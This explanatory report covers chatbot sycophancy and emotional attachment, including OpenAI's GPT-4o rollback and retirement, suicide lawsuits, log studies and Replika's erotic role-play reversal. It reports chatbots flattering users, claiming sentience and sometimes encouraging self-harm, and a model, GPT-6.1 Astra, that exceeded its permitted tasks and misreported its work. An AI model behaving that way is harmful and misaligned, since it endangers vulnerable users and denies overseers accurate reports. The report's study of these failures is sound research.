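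In a court filing that November, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said a full reading of the chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused it. The company's two main points, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), were that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing disturbing and said, as Metz reported, that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

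OpenAI's count of helpline recommendations does not rule out harm, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still do harm in its other messages. After the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. A judge coordinated their case with 12 others in January 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In August the court was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

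### Inside 19 sets of conversations

Press reports and lawsuits quote a few messages from each case, but *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Some had answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people in this position. One of the 19 had died by suicide. Of the 4,761 conversations, 81.0% were with GPT-4o and 11.8% with GPT-5, although the researchers could not tell which model nine participants had used.

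The team, which included a psychiatrist, read logs and listed 53 behaviours by users and chatbots, later reduced to 28. One was telling the user that an idea had grand or historic significance. There were too many messages to check by hand for every behaviour, so the researchers used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well it fitted each behaviour, using the three previous messages as context. The threshold for a match was 7 for most behaviours and 9 for those concerning self-harm or violence.

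To check the method, the researchers judged 560 examples by hand. Gemini agreed with the majority of the human raters 77.9% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its score was 0.566, slightly below the 0.613 for agreement among the humans on a similar scale. Gemini's agreement with the humans was poor for some kinds of message. It was only 0.08 for messages in which a chatbot misrepresented its abilities, so that count is unreliable.

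More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy. That figure overstates the problem because it includes summaries of what the user had just said, which made up 36.3% of the messages and which any attentive listener might offer. It is more worrying that 37.5% of the messages attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation.

Every participant in the logs also expressed friendship or romantic interest towards the chatbot, and the chatbots implied or claimed that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at a similar point. For these people, flattery and attachment occurred in the same conversations, often with the same model.

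Two researchers read every message that Gemini had marked as expressing suicidal thoughts and confirmed 69 of them. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%.

The study cannot show how common any of this is, because the researchers recruited people whose conversations had gone badly. They had no comparison group of contented users, who might have received just as much praise, and few participants supplied any medical history. It is also unclear whether romance lengthens conversations or long conversations lead to romance. The researchers grouped all versions of GPT-4o together, so their results do not separate GG from HH. They also found sycophancy and delusions in the GPT-5 conversations, but had too few conversations with that model to say whether it was better. OpenAI helped fund the work with a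 gift and computing credits.

### Why a trial would not reveal it

The best source on scale is OpenAI itself. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 and 1.2 million people, with some overlap.

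OpenAI made these estimates after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default, so they do not show how many people were in difficulty during the months when GG was in use. If GPT-5 was safer, the earlier numbers may have been higher. The estimates also do not show that ChatGPT caused the symptoms, since some people in any group of 800 million will be psychotic or manic in a given week.

Percentages this small are very hard to detect in an ordinary product trial. Suppose OpenAI tries a new version on 100,000 people (it has not published the real size of its trials). At a rate of 0.15%, 150 of them would show heightened attachment. Even if all 150 stopped using ChatGPT, the daily return rate would fall by at most 0.15 percentage points, and in a group this size, chance alone can easily move it that much. But attached users are more likely to come back than to leave, so the new version might even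 look better.

The company could instead count the attached users directly and compare that number with the count from an equal-sized group on the old version. Chance typically shifts the difference between two such groups by only about 20 users, so the company would easily detect a doubling from 150 to 300. But a 10% increase, from 150 to 165, would be indistinguishable from chance. Among 800 million users, an increase of that size would mean another 120,000 attached people.

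Imperfect detection makes the comparison harder still. In a group of 100,000 people that included 150 attached users, software that recognised 80% of them and wrongly flagged one in every thousand of the others would find 120 real cases and about 100 false ones. OpenAI raised this difficulty, comparing it to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

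### How much the rollback achieved

There is a good case that the rollback worked. At least one user said that the update, HH, had praised their decision to stop taking medication, and restoring the previous version, GG, was the fastest way to protect everyone else. Going back further would have made ChatGPT worse at mathematics and coding, and might not have made it less flattering, because OpenAI did not yet have a launch test for sycophancy to compare older versions. Just over three months later, the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered people much less. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media compared the two models in October 2025 and found GPT-5 safer. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it was better at detecting mental health problems.

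The case against rests on the same three months. OpenAI's leaders knew that GG was sycophantic, yet the company made it the default again, called it balanced and relied on a system prompt to restrain it while they prepared something better. People continued to have crises during that time. After launching GPT-4o's replacement, OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users who missed it. It was still OpenAI's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when the company withdrew it in February 2026, according to *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026).

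The first case is a fair defence of what OpenAI did in the last week of April, but it doesn't show that OpenAI fixed the flattery. The rollback removed the widely mocked version, and the larger reduction in flattery came from new training in August.

The training that greatly reduced flattery in GPT-5 did much less for attachment. When OpenAI later wrote a set of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, its automated graders judged that the August version of GPT-5 had responded as the company wanted in only 50% of them, compared with 97% for an updated version in October. Because the conversations were deliberately difficult, these scores don't show how often ordinary conversations went wrong. Clinicians recruited by OpenAI reviewed 507 responses and found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the update than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time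 in reviews of this kind. The Stanford team found that GPT-5 could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that it still responded poorly when people said they felt addicted to chatbots.

### The promises of May 2025

OpenAI promised on 2 May to test for sycophancy before each launch, and about three months later it published scores from such a test with GPT-5. It has been less open about the standard a model must reach. Its assurance, quoted in Dataconomy (2025), that GPT-5's optional personalities "meet or exceed our bar on internal evals" does not specify that standard. Later in August, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer and said that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* pointed out that OpenAI had not explained how the new model's "Good question" differed from flattery.

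Outside research suggests that AI models still tend to flatter users. In a study published in Science in March 2026, 11 models endorsed users' positions 49% more often than humans did, according to Business Standard. Because the study compares models with people, it does not show whether ChatGPT has improved since GG, the version OpenAI restored in the rollback.

OpenAI took longer to add attachment to its launch tests. In August 2025 it still described emotional dependency as hard to measure, and it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests in October, two months after the Raines sued. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports higher scores on such tests that December, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a further improvement in tests for users under 18. Under the rules described there, a model should not encourage exclusive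 or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age.

OpenAI has also shared more about small updates, as it had promised. In August 2026 it published separate safety scores for the May and June updates to GPT-5.5 Instant, one of its chat models.

OpenAI still faced commercial pressure after the rollback. In October 2025, the month of the attachment estimates, Nick Turley told all employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange", and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. In November OpenAI made ChatGPT warmer and more conversational again. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) warned that this could be dangerous for isolated or vulnerable people. OpenAI also kept using users' preferences in training. GPT-5 came with a router that picks which model will answer a message,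 and OpenAI continuously trains it on signals that include how often users prefer a response.

The other main promise was to block a launch over a model's behaviour, even when the A/B test looked good. Outsiders can seldom check this, because companies rarely announce the models they decide not to release. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a few weeks before the model's planned debut. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects. It had improved in others, such as giving up less readily on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

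The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra fits the wording of OpenAI's promise. The May post named hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a launch, and a model that misreports its own actions has a problem with deception. But OpenAI made the promise after a different kind of failure, when the only evidence against HH was the unease of some expert staff. Astra failed tests that measured its fault directly, and customers would not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then gives a false account of its work. The decision shows that OpenAI will hold back a model over bad behaviour, but it is weak evidence that the company would hold back a charming model that users preferred.

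In March 2026, OpenAI made a decision more closely related to attachment when it indefinitely postponed an erotic mode for ChatGPT that Altman had announced the previous autumn. The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) reports that staff had objected over safety and mental health, and that advisers feared the feature could become a "suicide coach". If so, OpenAI stopped a product that many users might have wanted before it could harm them. But the same account, from a news site that has since closed, mentions errors in checking users' ages, doubts among investors and a shift in strategy away from consumer products, so concern about attachment may not have decided the matter.

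## GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

In August 2025 OpenAI gave in to its users for a second time, this time over the removal of GPT-4o. On 7 August the company launched GPT-5 and made it the default in ChatGPT. Each account lost GPT-4o and several other older models when it received GPT-5. An OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat that people would no longer have to pick a model for each task. Users had no transition period, and anyone who reopened an old conversation with GPT-4o got replies from GPT-5.

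OpenAI knew that GPT-4o had a problem with attachment. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quotes a post from shortly before GPT-5's launch, in which the company admitted that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". But OpenAI does not seem to have expected users to mourn the model. During the launch demonstration, it asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*).

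### From removal to restoration

On Friday Altman and several colleagues answered questions on Reddit. People asked for GPT-4o more than for anything else, according to TechRadar's *'We hear you'*. "ok, we hear you all on 4o", Altman wrote. He promised to bring the model back for ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, and to watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it.

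OpenAI made the promise on Friday 8 August, about a day after the launch. Willison copied Altman's Reddit reply into his blog at noon Pacific time that day, six minutes after it appeared, and VentureBeat had updated its article by early evening. Other accounts suggest a later date. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* dates the promise to Sunday 10 August, and Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* refers to posts over the weekend.

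The Sunday date probably belongs to a later message, in which Altman told a user "It's back!" According to Gizmodo, subscribers at that point had to switch on a setting to see older models. On 12 August, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-4o returned to the menu for all paying users without their having to change a setting, though GPT-5 remained the default. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

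As in April, OpenAI could act quickly because it had the older model ready. It had never stopped offering GPT-4o to outside developers.

Attachment was only one cause of the protest. On launch day, the software that routes each query to a version of GPT-5 broke. This made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", Altman said in a post that Willison reproduces. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) links GPT-4o's return to customers who cancelled their subscriptions, but OpenAI has not said how many did.

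The terms of GPT-4o's return also point to a commercial motive. OpenAI restored the model only for paying subscribers. If it had mainly wanted to spare attached users a painful break, it would have had reason to include free users, who needed GPT-4o just as much. Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* complained that excluding them abandoned many vulnerable people. The cost of running an old model may explain the restriction.

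On 11 August, in the week that OpenAI restored GPT-4o, Altman discussed the protest in a long post on X. He wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology, and that suddenly removing models they relied on for work had been a mistake. He thought it fairly clear what to do about a user who could not tell fiction from reality. He worried more about people who think they feel better after talking to ChatGPT but are "unknowingly nudged away from their longer term well-being", a subtler harm that customers cannot see.

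Restoring the model may still have been the kinder choice. Replika's users had grieved when their companions changed overnight in 2023, and one Reddit user quoted by Windows Central linked OpenAI's recent changes to an eating disorder relapse. Platformer argued that people should have at least several months to move from one model to another. A gradual withdrawal might have protected attached users better than a sudden removal or an indefinite return. But in August OpenAI did not describe the restoration that way. It tied GPT-4o's future to how much people used it, so the most dependent users would do the most to keep it available.

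OpenAI soon put a limit on the restored model. On 2 September, a week after Adam Raine's parents sued, it announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which one the user had selected. A subscriber who had chosen GPT-4o could now get replies from GPT-5 at the most emotional point of a conversation. This might help someone in acute distress, but it would do much less for someone who was slowly coming to depend on pleasant, untroubled conversations with GPT-4o.

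### Why people wanted GPT-4o back

Many of the protesters posted on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August. Two researchers read every post and marked which, if any, of ten categories it fitted. A post could fit more than one. They found signs of relational attachment, such as treating GPT-4o as a friend or unique companion, in 402 posts (27%). Practical dependence on the model for work and other tasks appeared in 192 (13%), and 93 of these also showed attachment. More than half of the posts fitted none of the categories.

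One person who had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business called its disappearance without notice "a huge blow to business". Others had spent months learning how to get good results from it and found GPT-5 less imaginative. A protester in Lai's collection did not care whether GPT-5 was cleverer, because "a lot of smart people are assholes". A Reddit user quoted by Willison relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration, role-play and long conversations that needed "emotional nuance", and had no use for a stronger coding model.

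People who were attached to GPT-4o described benefits as well as grief. They said it comforted them when they were depressed, listened without judging them and gave them a sense of home. One credited it with saving them from anxiety and depression. Nobody can check these accounts, and a person can feel helped by something that is also isolating them. But many of the reports of harm are the same kind of evidence, so it would be inconsistent to believe only those.

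Lai also found that anger about losing a choice was partly separate from grief. Of the posts with strong words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% mentioned users' rights, compared with about 15% of other posts, but they were no more likely to mention friendship or loss. Only 31 posts used such words, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Some protesters might have been satisfied if OpenAI had asked them first.

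Few people talked about moving to a competitor. Lai suggests that many could not imagine it because they thought their companion existed only in GPT-4o. One wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." This user could not replace Rui by switching to another company's product, and could only ask OpenAI to bring him back. A strong bond therefore makes customers less likely to leave and more likely to oppose changes to the product, including changes that would make it safer.

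Wu followed the campaign for longer, collecting 61,846 original posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. There were far too many to read by hand, so Wu had GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, classify them. It found an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, or for objecting to its treatment, in 22,879 posts. Each could count towards two kinds of reason:

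| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and emotional connection | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No adequate replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personal support and shared working history | 11.4% |

Posts often combined practical and emotional reasons. Of those that mentioned personal support or a shared working history, 63% also mentioned trust or emotional connection. Someone who has spent several months writing a novel with a chatbot may not be able to separate missing its help from missing its company.

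About a fifth of the posts that made a demand objected to OpenAI's interventions in how the model behaved, including safety mechanisms and switching models during conversations. Some of the people OpenAI was trying to protect were therefore asking it to stop. Wu's percentages are provisional because a human has so far checked only the reasons, on a sample of 200 posts, and agreed only moderately with the computer models on several of those reasons.

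In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) examined 150 posts from the first two days, 8 and 9 August, and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people think about themselves and their relationships, but part of it may come from the method, because Naito put doubtful posts in the more emotional category and posts with an ambiguous emotional tone were more common in Japanese.

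None of these studies can show how many ChatGPT users were attached to GPT-4o. The posts Lai studied came from 381 accounts, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, and people who post under a protest hashtag care more than most users. Lai and Wu drew on the same hashtag, so their findings are not independent. The studies are better evidence of what the protesters wanted, and OpenAI was responding to the protesters.

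### Did the newer models lose their empathy?

Many protesters called GPT-4o's successors cold. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), Keeman and Keeman tested this claim with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and romantic attachment to a chatbot. Each script had ten messages from an imaginary user. They ran every script five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which produced 2,100 replies. A language model then scored each reply out of 10 on several measures that a clinical psychologist had designed.

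GPT-4o averaged 8.73 for empathy and GPT-5-mini 8.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5-mini was better at noticing a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but slightly worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70).

The gaps were larger in some scripts than the averages suggest. When a 17-year-old in one script disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising a crisis fell to 3.6 early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In another script, a lonely retiree gradually came to depend on the chatbot. GPT-4o's score fell from 10 at the start to 4 by the eighth message, but GPT-5-mini's stayed close to 10.

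If these results are right, users noticed that the chatbot's manner had changed but could not easily tell that it had become safer. A person in distress is poorly placed to judge whether a chatbot has recognised the danger, so somebody who found GPT-4o comforting might never learn that it had missed a warning sign.

The finding about empathy is weaker than the paper's title suggests. All three models scored near the top of the scale, which left little room for a difference to appear. The measure covered recognising and validating emotions, but the protesters may have missed GPT-4o's playfulness or its praise. The scoring software belongs to the first author's company, and the researchers have not yet compared its scores with human clinicians' ratings. They also tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, instead of the main GPT-5 chat model that replaced GPT-4o in August. Their version of GPT-4o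 may also have differed from the one people missed, since the latest dated version OpenAI offers developers is from November 2024, before the March 2025 update.

Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent, and that people remembered its best moments and forgot the rest. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and people did not become similarly devoted to it. Keeman and Keeman reply that few people used o4-mini for conversation. This is plausible, but it leaves their explanation untested.

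### The commercial case for warmth

By October, managers at OpenAI saw the safer model as a commercial problem. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Nick Turley wrote in the "Code Orange" announcement that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". The announcement came with a target of 5% more daily users.

It is unclear how much the safer model hurt ChatGPT's growth. Weekly users rose from about 700 million in August to 800 million in the autumn, so people were not leaving in large numbers. Growth might have been faster with a warmer model, or rivals might have improved. But even a mistaken belief that the safer model was driving users away could influence what OpenAI did next.

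In mid-October Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now make ChatGPT more like a friend again. Customers could choose personalities such as "friendly", "candid" and "quirky", and the company later added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. In its retirement notice for GPT-4o, OpenAI (2026) said that feedback from people who preferred the old model had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

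These settings let users who want brisk answers avoid the warmth that others find comforting. They also leave the decision to the user, and the people most at risk of dependence may well choose the warmest setting. In March 2026, however, OpenAI reduced its chatbot's use of teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which tempt people to keep talking and are easy to spot in a single reply.

The erotic mode Altman announced that month would have reversed a ban on adult content that OpenAI had imposed on developers in 2021, after the debate over Replika. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that OpenAI's staff had identified a risk that the plan would lead to compulsive use and emotional over-reliance, and displace offline relationships. The company's outside advisers on well-being learned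 in January 2026 that OpenAI was going ahead anyway. They objected unanimously, warning that users could become unhealthily dependent and that children could gain access.

The second danger was considerable because OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages had at one point mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so an error rate like that could have let in about 12 million of them.

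OpenAI postponed the launch early in March and shelved the plan indefinitely later that month. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Besides the commercial reasons, Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* points to the lawsuits the company already faced over users' suicides. The advisers' objections alone were evidently not enough, because OpenAI kept the plan for about two months after hearing them. In September 2026, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, in the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica, reported that the restrictions remained and the feature still had no launch date.

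### The retirement of February 2026

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. This gave users 15 days' notice, although Altman had promised plenty. The company said it had now built the qualities users valued in GPT-4o into newer models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

Some press reports applied this percentage to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and arrived at 800,000 people, but the percentage is a share of daily users. If 400 million people used ChatGPT on a given day (an invented figure), 0.1% of them would be 400,000. More people would use GPT-4o at least once in a week than on a single day, but OpenAI's percentage is not enough to calculate how many more.

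The percentage also understates how popular GPT-4o was among people who could still use it, because only paying customers could select it. If one user in 20 paid (again an invented figure), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users.

Users protested again, but this time OpenAI did not give in. Wu found that #keep4o posts on X peaked around the retirement, at a higher level than in August, so the number of posts cannot explain why the first protest succeeded and the second failed. In August OpenAI had replaced the familiar default model of hundreds of millions of people with a new one that was malfunctioning. Most of them had stopped using GPT-4o well before February, and by then the company had much less business to lose.

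OpenAI also had more legal reason to retire GPT-4o. The Raines' lawsuit and the 12 others coordinated with it were still pending. The Raines' case concerns conversations from when GPT-4o was the default. Retiring the model could not affect claims about past conversations, but it would prevent further GPT-4o conversations in ChatGPT that could lead to new claims. Some people at OpenAI also wanted it retired for safety reasons. In November, a member of its technical staff who posts on X as roon called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon.

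Altman said in February that relationships with chatbots were no longer an abstract concept and were something "we got to worry about more", Fortune (2026) reported. But he did not mention GPT-4o's retirement directly, and OpenAI did not cite safety or the lawsuits as a reason for it in its notice.

The company's other retirements make its stated explanation fairly credible. On the same day it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI also removed GPT-4.1, o4-mini and the original GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o in August. It retired GPT-5.1 in March. OpenAI might well have retired GPT-4o at about this time even if nobody had sued. Four days after removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, OpenAI also withdrew the developer version that had tracked the one in ChatGPT, so users could no longer reach that version through another company's app.

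## Replika's removal and partial return of erotic role-play

More than two years before GPT-4o's return, attached users persuaded another company to restore an older chatbot. Replika is a companion app that Eugenia Kuyda launched in 2017 through her company Luka, after building a chatbot from the messages of a friend who had died. Users name their companion and design its appearance. Basic conversation is free. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) gave the subscription price as $19.99 a month, about $70 a year or $299.99 for life. Subscribers could change their companion from a friend into a partner, spouse, sibling or mentor, and could also talk to it by voice.

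In *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, a February 2023 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Kuyda described a companion that is available 24 hours a day, never judges and is "always there on your side". *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises a study by Laestadius and colleagues of 582 Reddit posts, in which users felt that Replika had its own needs and emotions that they had to look after. That gives people a reason to open the app even when they want nothing from it.

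Luka also trained its model on users' reactions. It told the Italian data protection authority that it used labels such as "like", "love" and "meaningless" on single messages, along with users' reports of whether a conversation had left them happy, neutral or sad. Like OpenAI's thumbs data, these signals don't measure any harm that appears later.

Kuyda estimated that about 40% of Replika's users wanted a romantic partner. Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, said the company had embraced sexual role-play once it realised this could increase subscriptions (Tong, 2023, *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, Reuters). Kuyda disputed that Replika had lured users with promises of sex, but PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* describes advertisements that offered "NSFW pics" and "hot roleplay".

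### OpenAI's dispute over Replika

Use of Replika, which then used OpenAI's language model, boomed during the pandemic. OpenAI's safety and policy researchers took a closer look at the app, and in 2020 the company began debating it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, signs that users had become dependent on Replika appeared on their forums when it began charging for erotic messages.

Gretchen Krueger tested how OpenAI's model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She and some colleagues thought letting Replika use the technology was risky. Others replied that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and OpenAI banned adult content in 2021.

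In this case, OpenAI noticed attachment harm without a lawsuit or a regulator pointing it out. But its new rule covered sexual content, which a moderator can recognise in a single message, and left developers free to build companions that people might depend on. Users' relationships with their Replikas also continued after the two companies parted. Replika moved to a version of GPT-2, an older and smaller model, which Luka said would let it add features faster and control the chatbot better, according to The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings*.

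### The change and the reversal

By January 2023, Vice reported, many users were complaining that their Replikas made unwanted sexual advances. They included users of the free version, which was not supposed to offer sexual content. Some reviewers said this had happened after they told the app they were underage.

On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the data of users in Italy. The order, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), found that Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block people who said they were children. It also noted that an app intended to change people's moods could increase the risks to emotionally vulnerable adults. Luka had 20 days to respond and faced a possible fine of €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue.

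Within days, users around the world found that their companions no longer responded to erotic role-play. Some companions replied "let's change the subject". Luka gave no warning and at first no clear explanation. Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver who had "married" his companion Lily Rose in the app, told Tong that she was "a shell of her former self". Moderators of the main Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention services. The filters also affected conversations that had nothing to do with sex. *replika your money or your wife* (2023), a hostile blog post that collects many such accounts, quotes one user who had to check every comment in case it set off a scripted reply.

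On 12 February Kuyda wrote that the filters were "here to stay". On 24 March, seven weeks after the change, she announced that anyone who had joined before 1 February could switch back to the earlier version. She told users that the only way to make up for their loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were", according to Inquirer Technology's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* (2023). Newer users would not get erotic role-play. Kuyda planned a separate app for them and anyone else who wanted romance, with psychologists and relationship experts advising on its design.

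The day after the announcement, Kuyda said that a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched back. This may mean that only a small minority badly wanted the old version, but many people could not yet have heard about the offer.

### Why Luka acted

Kuyda denied that the Italian order or investor pressure had caused the removal, and said the filters had been in preparation long before the order. Her explanation was that scripts had once supplied most of Replika's emotional dialogue, but a generative model now produced 80% to 90% of the conversation, and Luka could not make an unfiltered model safe for everyone.

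This has some support, since users had complained about unwanted advances before the order. But the Garante had not told Luka to remove erotic role-play, and its order covered only Italy, where Luka complied by blocking the app. Luka did not need to change companions elsewhere, such as Lily Rose in Denver, to obey the order.

But the change came within days of the order, and regulators elsewhere in Europe could have taken up the same complaints. Luka also described the partial return of sexual conversations differently to the Garante and to its users. The regulator's later decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (Garante privacy, 2025), summarises a letter of 31 March 2023 in which Luka asked it to lift the block. One of the steps Luka said it had taken with reference to the order was limiting sexual conversations to users who were active on 1 February. A week earlier, Luka had presented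 the same arrangement to those users as giving their partners back.

Both statements served Luka's interests. A company that wants a regulator to lift a ban will list every helpful measure, whatever its original purpose, and one facing angry customers may not want to admit that it acted out of fear of a fine. Judging from the dates, Luka may well have been preparing filters already and introduced them sooner, or more strictly, because of Italy.

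The reason for the reversal is much clearer. Kuyda's announcement cited users' stories of how the change had hurt them. Luka also had commercial reasons to listen, since angry customers were asking for refunds and leaving one-star reviews. The Decoder reports that Luka had considered limiting romantic conversations around 2018 but decided against it because users said these conversations helped with loneliness and sadness.

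### Measuring the grief

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023, 3,072 from before the change and 9,721 from after it. They used language models to classify each post as positive, negative or neutral and to label its main emotion. The forums averaged about 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day before the change, and 60 positive and 141 negative posts a day afterwards. Many of the apparently joyful posts were jokes, nostalgia or tips for getting round the filters.

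The researchers found that the daily share of negative forum posts rose by 11 percentage points after 3 February 2023. It had fallen by 1 point after the same date in 2022, so the anger was not seasonal. It also fell by 4 points after Replika launched an unrelated feature, Ask Replika, in June 2023, so users did not react this way to every update.

The researchers also read 100 posts that the software had labelled as sad. In 60 of them, the writer was sad about changes to their Replika, and 40 described losing it. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. At the earlier rate, about 13 of the later posts would have mentioned them. Mentions of refunds rose from 3 to 321.

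*Alignment Is Not Enough* presents the fivefold rise in mental health posts as part of the first causal evidence that changing an app can harm its users. De Freitas and colleagues are more cautious and say the Reddit data cannot establish causation. The number of posts per day quadrupled, and the people who posted in February may have differed from those who posted in January.

Their causal evidence comes from an experiment with 320 users of various companion apps, most of whom thought of their companion as a friend. Each imagined an update. Some read that their companion was unchanged, and others that it had turned cold and rejected them. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the old version. They then rated how much they would mourn, on a scale up to 100:

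| Imagined update | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turned cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The option to go back reduced the grief but did not remove it. Participants whose companion had turned cold still felt that it had lost its identity, even when they could restore it. De Freitas and colleagues argue that this sense of lost identity causes the grief. Their statistics fit that explanation, but participants rated both feelings at the same time, so the ratings cannot show which came first. People may also be poor at predicting how much an imagined loss would hurt.

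Another experiment, with 302 users, showed that an update can upset people even if it doesn't make their companion worse. Participants who imagined their companion gaining better language skills scored 21 for mourning, compared with 14 for those who imagined no change. The score reached 40 among those who imagined that new abilities let the companion love more than 600 other users at once.

An update designed to reduce dependence could have a similar effect. If it made a companion end late-night conversations and encourage its user to call a friend, some users might welcome the change. Others would probably feel the same coldness as in the experiment and ask for the old companion back.

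### The Italian proceedings after 2023

In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend its block if Luka met six conditions, including a clearer privacy policy, an age check at registration and a plan to keep out minors. Luka promised that Italian users would get romantic but not sexual conversations when the service returned.

In April 2025, the Garante found that Luka had broken European data protection law in 2023 and that its age checks were still weak. A child could register with a false date of birth, correct it in the app and keep using Replika. Luka had introduced a 24-hour wait to stop rejected children from trying again with a different date, but they could avoid it by using a private browsing window and another email address. Garante privacy's *AI* (2025), a press release of 19 May, announced a €5 million fine and a new investigation into how Luka trained its model. Luka appealed,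 and in May 2026 the regulator's website still listed the appeal as pending.

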